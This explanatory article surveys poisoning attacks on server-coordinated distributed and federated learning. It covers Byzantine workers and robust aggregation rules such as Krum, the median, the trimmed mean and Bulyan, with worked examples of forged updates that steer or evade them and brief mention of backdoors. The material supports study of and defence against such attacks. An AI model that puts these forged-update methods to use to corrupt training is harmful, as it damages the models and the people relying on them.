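# Poisoning attacks on server-coordinated distributed learning: what has been demonstrated

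## What is centralized distributed learning, and what counts as poisoning it?

Centralized distributed learning trains a single machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine, or worker, uses some of the training data to compute a proposed change to the model, and one server combines the proposals to update the model. Companies train this way because one machine would be too slow, or because the data sit on phones or in hospitals and cannot leave. The server therefore depends on computations it did not perform, often on data it cannot see. In a poisoning attack, someone who controls some of the workers, their data or their messages exploits this dependence to try to degrade the model or give it behaviour its owner does not want.

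### One round of training

A model's answers depend on its parameters, a long list of numbers written as x. A cost function Q(x) measures how badly the model does on the training data, for instance how often it finds a cat in a picture that has none. The gradient of Q at x is a vector with one slope for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Suppose a model had only one parameter and its cost were (x − 3)². At x = 5 the slope is 4, so with a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.1 the parameter moves to 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 4.6, which is closer to the best value of 3. Real training sets are too large to compute the exact gradient at every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, called a minibatch. The estimate is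 noisy but right on average, and the noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

Many machines can draw samples in parallel, and this is the usual reason for distributing SGD. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the standard procedure. In round t the parameter server broadcasts the current parameters x(t) to all n workers. Worker i draws a sample, computes an estimate Vᵢ of the gradient and sends it back. The server then applies a function F, the aggregation rule, to the n vectors and takes a step:

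x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

where γ is the learning rate. Ordinarily F is the average. If three workers in the example above report slopes of 3.8, 4.1 and 4.1, the server averages them to 4.0 and moves to 4.6 as before. Nothing in the formula checks that a reported vector came from real data or from any computation at all, and plain averaging leaves the server so exposed that researchers have proposed robust aggregation rules to replace it.

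In the synchronous version of this procedure, the server waits for a vector from every worker before updating the model. A crashed worker would hold up all the others, so Blanchard and colleagues have the server treat a missing vector as zero.

### From the data centre to the phone

When one organization owns both the machines and the data, it can prepare the data to suit the algorithm. *Federated Optimization* (2015) describes the traditional approach, which is to collect all the examples in a data centre, shuffle them, and divide them evenly among the workers. Every worker then draws from the same distribution, independently of the others, so the data is "independent and identically distributed" (IID). All honest workers therefore estimate the same gradient, and their vectors differ only by sampling noise.

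Federated learning does not assume that workers' data are IID. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train models on phones, where the useful examples are the messages people type and the photos they take. Each phone keeps its examples and sends the server only an update. The data are not IID because each phone reflects its user's habits, and some phones hold far more examples than others. Q is the loss over all the examples, and Qₖ is the loss over those of worker k. If the examples were assigned to workers at random, Qₖ would on average equal Q. In the non-IID case, Qₖ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to Q, and an honest worker may report an update very different from those of other workers.

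Phones are also slow and hard to reach, so it helps to do more work between messages. In McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, Federated Averaging, the server picks a random fraction of the workers in each round. Each picked worker starts from x(t), takes many SGD steps on its own data and returns the resulting model. The server averages the returned models, weighting each worker by the number of examples it holds. A phone that goes through 600 examples five times in minibatches of ten takes 300 steps before returning its model. If every worker instead took one step on all its data, the algorithm would be ordinary gradient descent, because averaging the resulting models gives the same result as taking one step along the average gradient.

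"Update" can therefore mean a gradient, a locally trained model, or the difference between that model and the one the server sent out. For a model difference, the formula above needs only a change of sign. The server subtracts a gradient because it points toward higher loss, but adds a model difference because it already points toward lower loss.

Federated learning itself comes in two sizes. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, call them cross-silo, where the workers are organizations such as banks or hospitals, and cross-device, where they are phones and other small devices. Their comparison with the data centre matters for what an attacker can do:

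| | Data centre | Cross-silo federated | Cross-device federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of workers | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
| Data | Shuffled and balanced at will | Private to each worker, not IID | Private to each worker, not IID |
| Participation | Potentially every round | Potentially every round | Probably once in a whole training run |
| Can the server address a particular worker? | Yes | Yes | No |

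According to Avent and colleagues, a typical application on phones uses 50 to 5,000 devices in each round, from a population of at least a million, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. They expect at least 5% of the selected devices to drop out of each round. Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-known product that learns this way.

"Centralized" in "centralized distributed learning" means that a central server coordinates the training, wherever the data are held. Other authors use "centralized learning" for training at a single site that holds all the data, as opposed to federated learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, does so in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. McMahan and colleagues call their own method "decentralized" because the data stay on the phones, although a central server coordinates every round. In peer-to-peer learning, which has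 no central server, workers exchange models with a few neighbours and no single copy of the model exists; attacks on it are a separate subject.

### Byzantine workers

The standard name for a worker that may do anything comes from research on reliable computers. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined divisions of an army camped around an enemy city. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan, but some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the prescribed algorithm, and the traitors "may do anything they wish". The algorithm has to ensure that all the loyal generals adopt the same plan and that a few traitors cannot talk them into a bad one. (Lamport later recalled that the generals were Albanian in the original title, until a colleague worried about offending Albanians.)

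The story was about hardware. A reliable system may have several processors compute the same result and vote on it, and the vote fails if a broken component tells different processors different things. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty input device that puts a marginal signal on a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. The processors are no better off than if someone had deceived them on purpose. Lamport and colleagues also allow for a "malicious intelligence", such as a person who operates a working processor in order to disrupt the system. Malice changes the defense in one respect, because keeping a saboteur from forging signatures takes cryptography, while a simpler scheme is enough against random faults.

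In machine learning, "Byzantine" kept both meanings. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and biases in how data samples reach the workers as practical sources of Byzantine failure. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes workers that sabotage the learning "either intentionally or inadvertently". One term can cover both because the server receives only a vector, and a guarantee that holds for any vector holds regardless of why the worker sent it. Such a guarantee is pessimistic, since there is no reason to expect a broken machine to send the most damaging vector. Avent and colleagues, who describe Byzantine attacks as worst-case untargeted attacks, note that a defender may have more leverage against milder ones.

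Byzantine learning differs from the generals problem in two ways. First, it does not require consensus, as *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) points out, because one server makes the decision, and the usual model assumes that the server is honest. A few traitors must still not be able to bring about a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues declined to formalize that requirement because they would have had to define a bad plan precisely. Researchers on Byzantine learning have had to define a bad step, and their definitions differ. Second, the generals need more than two-thirds of their number to be loyal when messages are unsigned, whereas work on learning usually assumes only that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine (f < n/2). At half or more, the error can be arbitrarily large, according to *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani,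 Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024).

### How to describe an attacker

Published attacks assume very different attackers, so a result means little without a description of the attacker it assumes. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) classifies attackers by objective, knowledge and capability, and the surveys by Avent and colleagues and by NIST use much the same scheme.

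Poisoning attacks differ first in what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, and the worker then follows the training procedure correctly. In model poisoning, the attacker chooses the update directly, which on a phone means breaking into the device and getting past the operating system's protections. An attacker might also sit on the network link and alter updates in transit. Avent and colleagues treat this as a variant of model poisoning and analyse the case of direct control over the worker, which gives the attacker at least as much power. An attacker who takes over the server can easily carry out any attack on the model, but that is a separate problem from Byzantine workers.

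In a data centre, the share of workers under an attacker's control is f of n machines in each round, though Xie and colleagues allow the identity of the bad machines to change between rounds. Federated learning has two shares, one of the whole population and one of the workers the server selects for a round. If an attacker holds 1% of a very large population and the server samples 100 devices, the attacker gets one device per round on average but none in about 37% of rounds. A single bad worker hardly matters among millions of phones but could do great harm among ten hospitals. It also matters whether the bad workers can coordinate, either within a round or by passing information to workers selected later.

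An attacker's knowledge has several parts that are easily confused. An attacker may know the model's current parameters, an outdated copy of them, or nothing. Because the server broadcasts the model, anyone who has broken into a selected worker sees the parameters, but someone who only tampers with data might not. Separately, an attacker may know the aggregation rule, the honest workers' data, or their updates. The term "white-box" does not specify which of these an attacker knows, because NIST uses it to mean full knowledge of the system, including training data, while Shejwalkar and colleagues use it to mean access to the shared model's parameters and outputs. Blanchard and colleagues assume the most knowledge, with an omniscient attacker whose Byzantine workers collude and know the aggregation rule and every vector that the honest workers propose. Critics reply that real workers see only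 a little local information, and Farhadkhani and colleagues build a paper around this objection. NIST justifies studying attackers with full knowledge on the grounds that they test a system against the worst case.

An attacker may poison a dataset once, before training starts, and the bad examples then influence every update that the worker computes from them. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this an offline attack. An attacker may instead send a bad update in a single round, perhaps because the server selects the attacker's phone only once. An online attacker acts repeatedly and adapts as the model changes. This requires continuous participation, which is normal in a data centre or a cross-silo system. An attacker using phones would need either to control a great many of them or to be lucky enough to have a few selected often.

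An untargeted attack may aim to keep training from converging at all, or merely to lower the model's final accuracy. The smaller aim can be more practical. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, since no reliable benchmark exists for the application. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy high and changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker chooses. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the model labels green cars as birds. The attacker can make the error depend on a small visual mark that is added to a picture later, or can make the model misread every green car without a mark. Avent and colleagues also warn that the two kinds of goal overlap, since an attack that ruins the model for everyone except a small group of users fits either description.

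### Why Byzantine workers include data poisoners

Byzantine workers may send the server anything, so f of them can reproduce any attack that poisons the data of f workers, provided they have the same information. If a worker follows its instructions and computes a vector V from corrupted examples, a Byzantine worker can compute V from the same examples and send it instead. The server receives the same inputs and takes the same step in both cases, in every round. A defence that withstands any f Byzantine workers therefore also withstands f workers with poisoned data.

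Poisoned training data cannot reproduce every attack available to a worker that writes its own messages. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. Such a worker can report a slope of 50, which an honest computation would never return, whatever the training data. Experiments are needed to show how much this extra freedom helps an attacker.

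The containment holds when the data poisoner and the Byzantine attacker control the same number of workers, but in practice they may not. Tampering with the data on a phone is easier than breaking into its software, so a data poisoner may reach many more phones. An attacker can also spread a few poisoned examples across every worker's data. Farhadkhani and colleagues treat this case separately, with b of the m examples on each worker open to corruption. If each of those workers counted as Byzantine, f would equal n, and no guarantee that requires f < n/2 would apply, even though most of the data were sound.

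## Why is averaging unsafe, and what replaced it?

An average gives every worker a share in the result and puts no limit on what a worker may send. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, in *Brief Announcement* (2017), proved that a single Byzantine worker can therefore dictate the server's output. Their lemma covers averaging and every other linear rule, meaning any rule of the form

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ

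with fixed non-zero weights λᵢ. Whatever vector U the attacker wants, one Byzantine worker can make F equal to U.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Suppose that worker n is the Byzantine one. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

When the server multiplies this vector by λₙ and adds the other terms, the honest contributions cancel and U remains. λₙ must be non-zero only because a worker with zero weight would have no effect on the sum.

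Plain averaging gives each of the n updates a weight of 1/n, so an attacker who wants the average to be U sends nU minus the sum of the honest updates. For example, if two honest workers send (1, 2) and (3, 2) and the attacker wants an average of (−5, 0), the attacker sends (−15, 0) − (4, 4) = (−19, −4). The server then computes (1 + 3 − 19)/3 = −5 and (2 + 2 − 4)/3 = 0. Because the server subtracts the average from the parameters, the first parameter moves up, although the honest updates would have moved it down.

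A small weight offers no protection, because the attacker can compensate by sending a longer vector. An attacker who also knows the learning rate γ can set U = (x(t) − x*)/γ and move the model to any parameters x* in a single round. In federated learning, one participant can scale its update in much the same way so that a backdoor survives averaging.

### What the attacker has to know

To hit U exactly, the attacker must know the weights and the weighted sum of the other workers' updates, though not each update separately. That is a lot to know about machines one does not control. However, the attack degrades gently when the attacker has to guess. Suppose the attacker estimates the average honest update as ĝ when it is really V̄, and sends nU − (n−1)ĝ. The server's average is then

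U + ((n−1)/n) · (V̄ − ĝ)

so the attacker misses the target by slightly less than the error in the guess. In the example, an attacker who guesses (1.5, 2.5) instead of the true honest average of (2, 2) sends (−18, −5), and the server computes about (−4.67, −0.33), close to the intended (−5, 0). With IID data, a worker can get a reasonable guess by computing an honest gradient on its own examples.

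Even an attacker who knows nothing can ruin an average by sending large random numbers. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) simulated 20 workers training a small network to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set. They replaced six of the 20 gradients with random vectors whose entries had mean zero and standard deviation 200. This adds noise with a standard deviation of about 24 to every coordinate of the average in every round. Training failed with averaging, but the network kept learning with every robust rule in the comparison.

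### Choosing an update by its neighbours

Blanchard and colleagues considered having the workers vote, as redundant processors do, but rejected the idea. If every worker recomputes the gradient on the same examples, the system loses the speed that using many machines was meant to provide. If the workers vote on a proposed update, they cannot check it any better than the server can. The server therefore has to judge the workers' vectors by comparing them with one another.

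A natural idea is to pick the update that is closest to all the others, measured by the total of its squared distances to them. This withstands one Byzantine worker but not two. Let the updates be single numbers, with four honest workers that all report 1. One colluder reports 100. The other reports 20.8, which is the mean of the remaining five values and hence also the mean of all six. The totals are:

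- for each honest value of 1: 99² + 19.8² ≈ 10,193
- for the value of 20.8: 4 × 19.8² + 79.2² ≈ 7,841
- for the value of 100: 4 × 99² + 79.2² ≈ 45,477

The server picks 20.8 because it is the mean of the reported values, and the mean of a set of points always has the smallest total squared distance to them. The first colluder's report moves the mean to wherever the pair wants it, and the second colluder reports that mean. If the first had reported 1,000, the second could have reported 200.8 and the server would have picked it.

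Updates far from the others still count in the total. An alternative is to examine every group of n − f updates, where n is the number of workers and f is the number that may be bad, and trust the most tightly packed group. However, the number of groups grows very quickly. With 30 workers, ten of whom may be bad, there are about 30 million groups of 20 to examine in each round.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, gets a similar effect cheaply by ignoring remote vectors. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) For each update Vᵢ, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it and adds up the squared distances to those alone:

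s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours j

It then applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The rule requires 2f + 2 < n, so tolerating two bad workers takes at least seven workers in total. If the example gains a fifth honest worker and the second colluder moves to the new mean of 17.5, the server counts three neighbours for each update. The second colluder's three nearest neighbours are all honest and each 16.5 away, so its score is about 817. Every honest worker has a score of 0, so the server applies an update of 1.

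Krum can still select a Byzantine update, but only if it lies near honest ones. At most f − 1 of the neighbours Krum counts for that update can come from other attackers, and the condition on n ensures that at least two are honest.

### What Krum guarantees

Blanchard and colleagues also had to define what a good enough step is. Let g be the true gradient and G an honest worker's random estimate of it, and let E denote an average over the random draws. A rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, if two conditions hold whatever the f Byzantine workers send:

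1. ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0
2. for r = 2, 3 and 4, a fixed combination of the moments of G bounds E‖F‖ʳ from above.

The brackets in the first condition denote the scalar product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart. The first condition therefore means that the server steps downhill on average. The second condition ties the size of the output to the size of honest estimates, which excludes rules that are right on average but occasionally return an enormous vector.

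Krum meets this definition if 2f + 2 < n and the honest estimates are accurate enough that η · √d · σ < ‖g‖. The number of parameters is d, and σ is the standard deviation of one coordinate of an honest update, so √d · σ is the typical length of the error in a whole update. The factor η depends on n and f, and is about 14.4 for 20 workers of whom six are bad, by the formula that Xie and colleagues reproduce. The guarantee then covers only rounds in which the true gradient is more than about 14 times as long as one worker's typical error. If the two were equally long, every worker would need a minibatch about 208 times as large for the guarantee to apply, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

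This is hard to satisfy, and it gets harder as training goes on because the gradient shrinks near a minimum. The convergence theorem therefore guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the gradient is no longer than η · √d · σ. Blanchard and colleagues describe the cost landscape there as "almost flat", but a model in such a region can still be a poor one.

*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the work, appeared at NeurIPS and presents Krum as the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed SGD. Its experiments used MNIST and Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails for training spam filters. According to the conference's published reviews, Krum did much better than averaging when a third of the workers were Byzantine, but much worse when there was no attack. One reviewer voted against the paper for this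 reason, arguing that nobody would accept the loss of accuracy without being sure that a third of the machines were hostile. Another asked why honest workers drew minibatches of only three examples, and noted that datasets this small do not need distributed training.

The minibatch size probably explains much of the lag. Krum applies only one worker's update, so with minibatches of three, each step uses three examples, while an average over 20 workers would use 60. Xie and colleagues also found Krum among the slowest rules when nobody attacked, in tests with 20 workers on MNIST, but the gaps between the rules were tiny.

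Blanchard and colleagues offered a partial remedy, Multi-Krum, which averages the m updates with the lowest scores instead of taking only the best. In their tests with m = n − f, it learned faster than Krum and withstood attacks better. Practitioners have preferred it since, although no one had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026). They measure a rule by a robustness coefficient κ*, the largest possible squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. A lower value is better, and no rule can get below f/(n − 2f).

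For 20 workers, six of them bad, that floor is 0.75. Their bounds put Krum's coefficient between 1.8 and 10.2, and Multi-Krum's (with m = 14) between 3 and 7.8. These ranges overlap, so at these numbers the case for Multi-Krum still rests on experiments. Krum is still available ready-made, for instance in the Flower framework for federated learning (Flower Labs, *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*, 2025).

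### One coordinate among a million

Krum compares whole vectors, which in a large model are far apart even when every worker is honest. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) presents an attack that exploits this distance.

Each coordinate of an honest update scatters around its true value with standard deviation σ. The squared difference between two honest updates therefore averages 2σ² in one coordinate and 2dσ² over all d coordinates, which puts the updates about σ√(2d) apart. For a model with a million parameters this is roughly 1,400σ. The attacker sends the average of the honest updates with a single coordinate moved by some amount B. The honest average lies in the middle of the cloud, so its squared distance to any honest update is only about dσ², half of what separates two honest workers. Moving one coordinate adds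 B² to that. The forged update still looks more central than an honest one as long as

dσ² + B² < 2dσ², that is, B < σ√d

With a million parameters, the attacker can shift the chosen coordinate by about 1,000σ, whereas an honest worker's value would rarely deviate by more than 3σ. Colluders who all send the same forged vector can shift it further, because the distances between their copies are zero. By the same reasoning, six colluders among 20 workers could shift the coordinate by about 1,560σ.

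All of this is consistent with the theorem about Krum. The theorem's condition limits the length of the error in the whole vector, so the attacker can concentrate all of the permitted error in one parameter. A neural network's loss function is not convex, and it has many valleys and flat regions of very different quality. Once the attacker has pushed a parameter far enough, SGD can settle in one of the bad regions, where it converges as the theorem guarantees but produces a useless model.

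El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against rules proven to be Byzantine-resilient. The damage ranged from severe to complete. The attack as described requires knowing the honest workers' average, which an omniscient attacker does, but they also give a variant that works without spying on the other workers. Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Cronus*, make a similarly modest assumption when they test attacks of this kind. Their attacker has some data from the same distribution as everyone else's and computes benign updates from it.

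### Median, trimmed mean and Bulyan

A shift of 1,000σ in one coordinate can be hidden in the distance between two vectors but is obvious when that coordinate is checked on its own. Several rules therefore process each coordinate separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses two of them for data that the operator has spread evenly across the machines.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate. If fewer than half the workers are bad, this value lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values of each coordinate and averages the rest, so it too needs n > 2f. Suppose five honest workers report 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one coordinate, and two attackers report 100. The plain average is 29.3. The median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean, which discards 0.8 and 0.9 along with the two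 values of 100. Both are close to the honest average of 1.0, but the attackers have still shifted them slightly upward.

Xie and colleagues studied a similar rule that averages the n − f values nearest the median, which in this example returns exactly 1.0. They also studied the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The rule that two colluders defeated used squared distances, but the geometric median uses plain distances, so a remote vector has much less influence. In their test with six noisy workers out of 20, both rules performed as if there were no attack. Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median were slightly slower, and Krum was among the worst.

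Bulyan, which El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed to counter their own attack, filters updates twice. The server first runs Krum (or another resilient rule) repeatedly, removing the selected update from the pool each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, in each coordinate, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. An update with one extreme coordinate may pass the first filter, but the second discards the extreme value. Bulyan requires a stricter limit on the number of bad workers, n ≥ 4f + 3.

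| Rule | What the server applies | Requirement | Most bad workers among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean of all updates | f = 0 | 0 |
| Krum | The one update with the lowest score | 2f + 2 < n | 48 |
| Median | The middle value of each coordinate | 2f < n | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | The mean of each coordinate without its f highest and f lowest values | 2f < n | 49 |
| Bulyan | The mean of the values nearest the median, among updates that Krum selected | 4f + 3 ≤ n | 24 |

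El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Bulyan reduces the attacker's leeway in a single coordinate by a factor on the order of √d. In their experiments, training with Bulyan under attack converged as if the server had used only honest gradients, though the workers needed larger minibatches. Bulyan still allows a small error in every coordinate. An error of one σ in each of a million coordinates produces an error vector 1,000σ long, and Chang and colleagues accordingly list an error that grows with √d for the median, Krum and Bulyan. Later attacks succeeded against the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan with fewer bad workers than the limits in the table.

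All of these rules also assume that honest workers roughly agree, which is doubtful in federated learning. If three honest workers have such different data that they report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), their average is one third in every coordinate, but their median is zero in every coordinate, so the model does not move. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) shows that existing rules can fail to converge when workers' data differ, even with no attacker present. It proposes averaging the updates in small random groups, then applying the robust rule to the group averages.

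### The network link and the server

The table counts only bad workers, but someone on the network can also tamper with the messages of good ones. Xie and colleagues (2018) modelled an attacker who can replace any value in transit, and can spread the false values across all the workers, provided that fewer than half of the n values for each coordinate are false. Suppose the correct update is (1, 1, 1) and the attacker changes one number in each of three messages, so the server receives (1000, 1, 1), (1, 1000, 1) and (1, 1, 1000). Every message is now corrupt, so Krum must fail, as must any rule that returns one of the vectors it receives. The coordinate-wise median returns (1, 1, 1), because each coordinate contains only one false value.

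Someone who can read the link also learns the honest updates, which an attacker must know for an exact attack on averaging. Altering the parameters that the server broadcasts is worse, because honest workers then compute correct gradients for the wrong model. If the altered parameters reach most workers, most updates are bad and no aggregation rule can help. Digital signatures on messages in both directions would expose such changes, so the attacker could only delay or delete messages.

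No aggregation rule protects against a compromised server, because the server runs the rule and an intruder there can switch it off or ignore its result. The server also stores the parameters, so the intruder can wait until the last round and replace them with any model, without having influenced a single worker. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server, and suggest replication for operators who cannot make that assumption. Several copies of the server would receive the same updates and apply the same deterministic rule, and the system would accept the result on which enough of the copies agree. Comparing results took too much computation for the workers, but it works for the server because the copies repeat only the aggregation, not the gradient computations.

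## How do attacks get past rules that discard outliers?

Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all rely on harmful updates lying further out than honest ones. Two papers from 2019 showed that attacks can succeed without outliers. Gradient estimates from small minibatches vary widely between workers, so a harmful update within that variation does not stand out as an outlier. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, used such updates to push every parameter slightly off course in every round. Xie and colleagues, in *Fall of Empires*, used them to make the server's step increase the loss.

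### A small shift in every parameter

Bulyan stops an attack that moves one coordinate a long way. Baruch and colleagues did the reverse and moved every coordinate a short way. In their setting, each worker trains the model on its own share of shuffled data and returns the resulting parameters. An attacker who controls f of the n workers proceeds as follows:

1. Let the f workers train honestly, which gives f samples of what an honest worker would report.
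2. For each parameter j, compute the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of those f values.
3. Have all f workers report the same vector, whose jth entry is μⱼ + zσⱼ.

The attacker does not need to see honest workers' updates. With IID data, the workers it controls are a small but representative sample of all workers, so it can use their updates to estimate the overall mean. With 12 workers, this estimate is typically off by about 0.29σ, where σ is the standard deviation of updates across workers.

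The number z determines how far the forged vector strays. Baruch and colleagues derived it for a version of the trimmed mean that averages the n − 2f values nearest the median, the same step that Bulyan performs last. An attacker whose value is the median is sure to be included. To get there the attacker needs a majority, which is ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ workers. It already has f of them, so it needs

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

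honest workers whose values happen to lie beyond the forged one. If honest values follow a normal distribution, a share Φ(z) of them lies below μ + zσ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. Baruch and colleagues take the largest z that satisfies

Φ(z) < (n − s)/n

In the example, 24 of 50 workers are corrupt. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs s = 2 more workers. The fraction is (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96, for which a table of the normal distribution gives z = 1.75. All 24 corrupt workers therefore report μ + 1.75σ, and this forged value becomes the median if two honest workers report higher values.

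The denominator in this formula is too large, because only the 26 honest workers can land beyond the forged value by chance, and 4% of 26 is about one worker, not two. For any one parameter, the chance that at least two of them do so is about 28%, whereas Baruch and colleagues expected it "with high probability". They seem to have corrected the formula before publication, since one of NeurIPS's published reviews of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) gives the fraction as (n − f − s)/(n − f). *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses the same form. With this fraction, z in the example falls to 1.43.

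Krum compares whole vectors, so an attack on it needs a separate argument. Baruch and colleagues reasoned that even the best honest worker has some parameters far from the mean, so a vector that is slightly off everywhere can still be the closest overall. The distances support this reasoning. Over d parameters with equal spread, an honest vector's squared distance is about (1 + z²)dσ² to the forged vector and 2dσ² to another honest one. These are equal at z = 1, and the zero distances between the forged copies then bring their Krum scores below those of the honest workers. Bulyan applies Krum and then a trimmed mean, so an update that gets past both should also get past Bulyan.

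### How much accuracy the models lost

Baruch and colleagues used 51 workers, of which up to 12 were corrupt, the most that Bulyan tolerates among that many workers. They trained a network with one hidden layer and almost 80,000 parameters on MNIST, and a convolutional network with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10. With no attack and plain averaging, the two models reached 96.1% and 59.6% accuracy.

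To learn how large a shift does damage, they first applied it to all 51 workers at once. A shift of 0.5σ per round lowered accuracy to 89.0% on MNIST and 28.4% on CIFAR-10. At 1σ the figures were 82.4% and 20.9%, and at 1.5σ they were 77.8% and 17.5%. Such small shifts matter because they always point the same way. Over 100 rounds, a constant push of 0.2σ adds up to 20σ, while the random errors of an average over 51 workers mostly cancel and add up to about 1.4σ. (The real displacement is smaller, because the gradient pulls back harder as the model moves away from its optimum.)

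In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, with 20% corrupt workers and z = 1, Baruch and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with the trimmed mean and 28% with averaging. These must be relative drops, because a model that starts at 59.6% cannot lose 66 percentage points. They also describe a fall from 59.6% to 55.6% as a 7% degradation. Krum's accuracy then comes to about 20%, nearly the same as when every worker shifted its parameters by 1σ. One would expect this if Krum picked a forged vector in almost every round.

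| Rule | Reported drop | Accuracy this implies | Estimated shift per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 28% | 42.9% | 0.2σ |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 32.8% | about 0.5σ |
| Bulyan | 52% | 28.6% | about 0.8σ |
| Krum | 66% | 20.3% | 1σ |

The last column is a rough calculation for ten forged values among 41 normally distributed honest ones, and it ranks the rules in the same order as the measured accuracies. Averaging does best because it dilutes the attack: ten of the 51 reports are off by 1σ, so the average is off by about 0.2σ. The trimmed mean undoes much of this dilution. The forged values pull the median up to about 0.33σ, which puts all ten among the 31 values nearest to it. The rule then discards the low honest values that would have balanced them. Bulyan's first stage can keep all ten forged vectors while discarding 20 honest ones, which raises the attacker's share from 20% to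 32% before the trimming starts. Krum uses a single update without averaging, so the model takes the full shift.

Baruch and colleagues give the same explanation for averaging. The rules ranked in the same order on MNIST, where 12 corrupt workers used z = 1.5. Baruch and colleagues do not recommend averaging, because a single corrupt worker can ruin it by other means. An attacker who does not know the server's rule could use one worker to ruin averaging and have the rest send the shifted vector.

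All these drops are relative to averaging without an attack, so part of the drop under Krum could come from Krum itself rather than the attack. That part is probably small, because Krum still reached 54.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a much weaker attack. With only 5% of the workers corrupt (two or three machines), accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

### The formula does not explain the experiments

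With 12 corrupt workers out of 51, the attacker would need s = 26 − 12 = 14 honest workers beyond the forged value. The original fraction is then 37/51, which gives z ≈ 0.60, and the corrected fraction is 25/39, which gives z ≈ 0.36. The experiments used larger values of z, 1 and 1.5.

Baruch and colleagues justify these values with their example of 50 workers, which allows z = 1.75. They say that z grows with more workers because s may still equal 2, and that they went no higher than 1.5 to leave room for errors in estimating μ and σ. However, s equals 2 only when the corrupt workers are two short of a majority, and in the experiments corrupt workers made up less than a quarter of the total.

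The attack worked anyway because a forged value can do harm without being the median. The trimmed mean keeps any value that is among those nearest the median, and Krum uses only the distances between vectors. The larger z is partly justified for Bulyan. If the first stage keeps all 12 forged vectors among the remaining 27, the attacker again needs only two honest workers, and the original formula gives z ≈ 1.45 (the corrected one gives 1.11). The formula is thus a rule of thumb for choosing z, and the server may still accept an update that exceeds it. The formula does describe the plain median well, which Baruch and colleagues did not test. Twelve workers out of 51 can shift the median by only about 0.4σ, whatever they send.

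In the version published at NeurIPS, Baruch and colleagues state the claim more carefully. Their abstract says that the attack requires high enough variance between the workers' gradients, and that the variance is high enough even on MNIST. They also added CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and found that fewer than 25% of the workers could halve accuracy on all three datasets.

One NeurIPS reviewer wondered whether the paper was close to a tautology, since it showed that defences fail outside the conditions under which their designers had proved they work. The criticism is logically fair, but the finding that ordinary training on MNIST falls outside those conditions was new. Another reviewer could not tell whether the corrupt workers in the experiments had estimated μ and σ from their own data alone. The printed algorithm suggests that they had, because it takes only the corrupt workers'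 vectors as input.

A third reviewer called the experiments oversimplified and pointed to DRACO, a defence in which several workers compute the same gradients so that the server can correct false ones. DRACO does not depend on what a harmful update looks like, so hiding one in the noise should not help. But it works only if the operator can give the same data to several workers, so Karimireddy and colleagues rule out such schemes for federated learning.

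### Backdoors inside the same range
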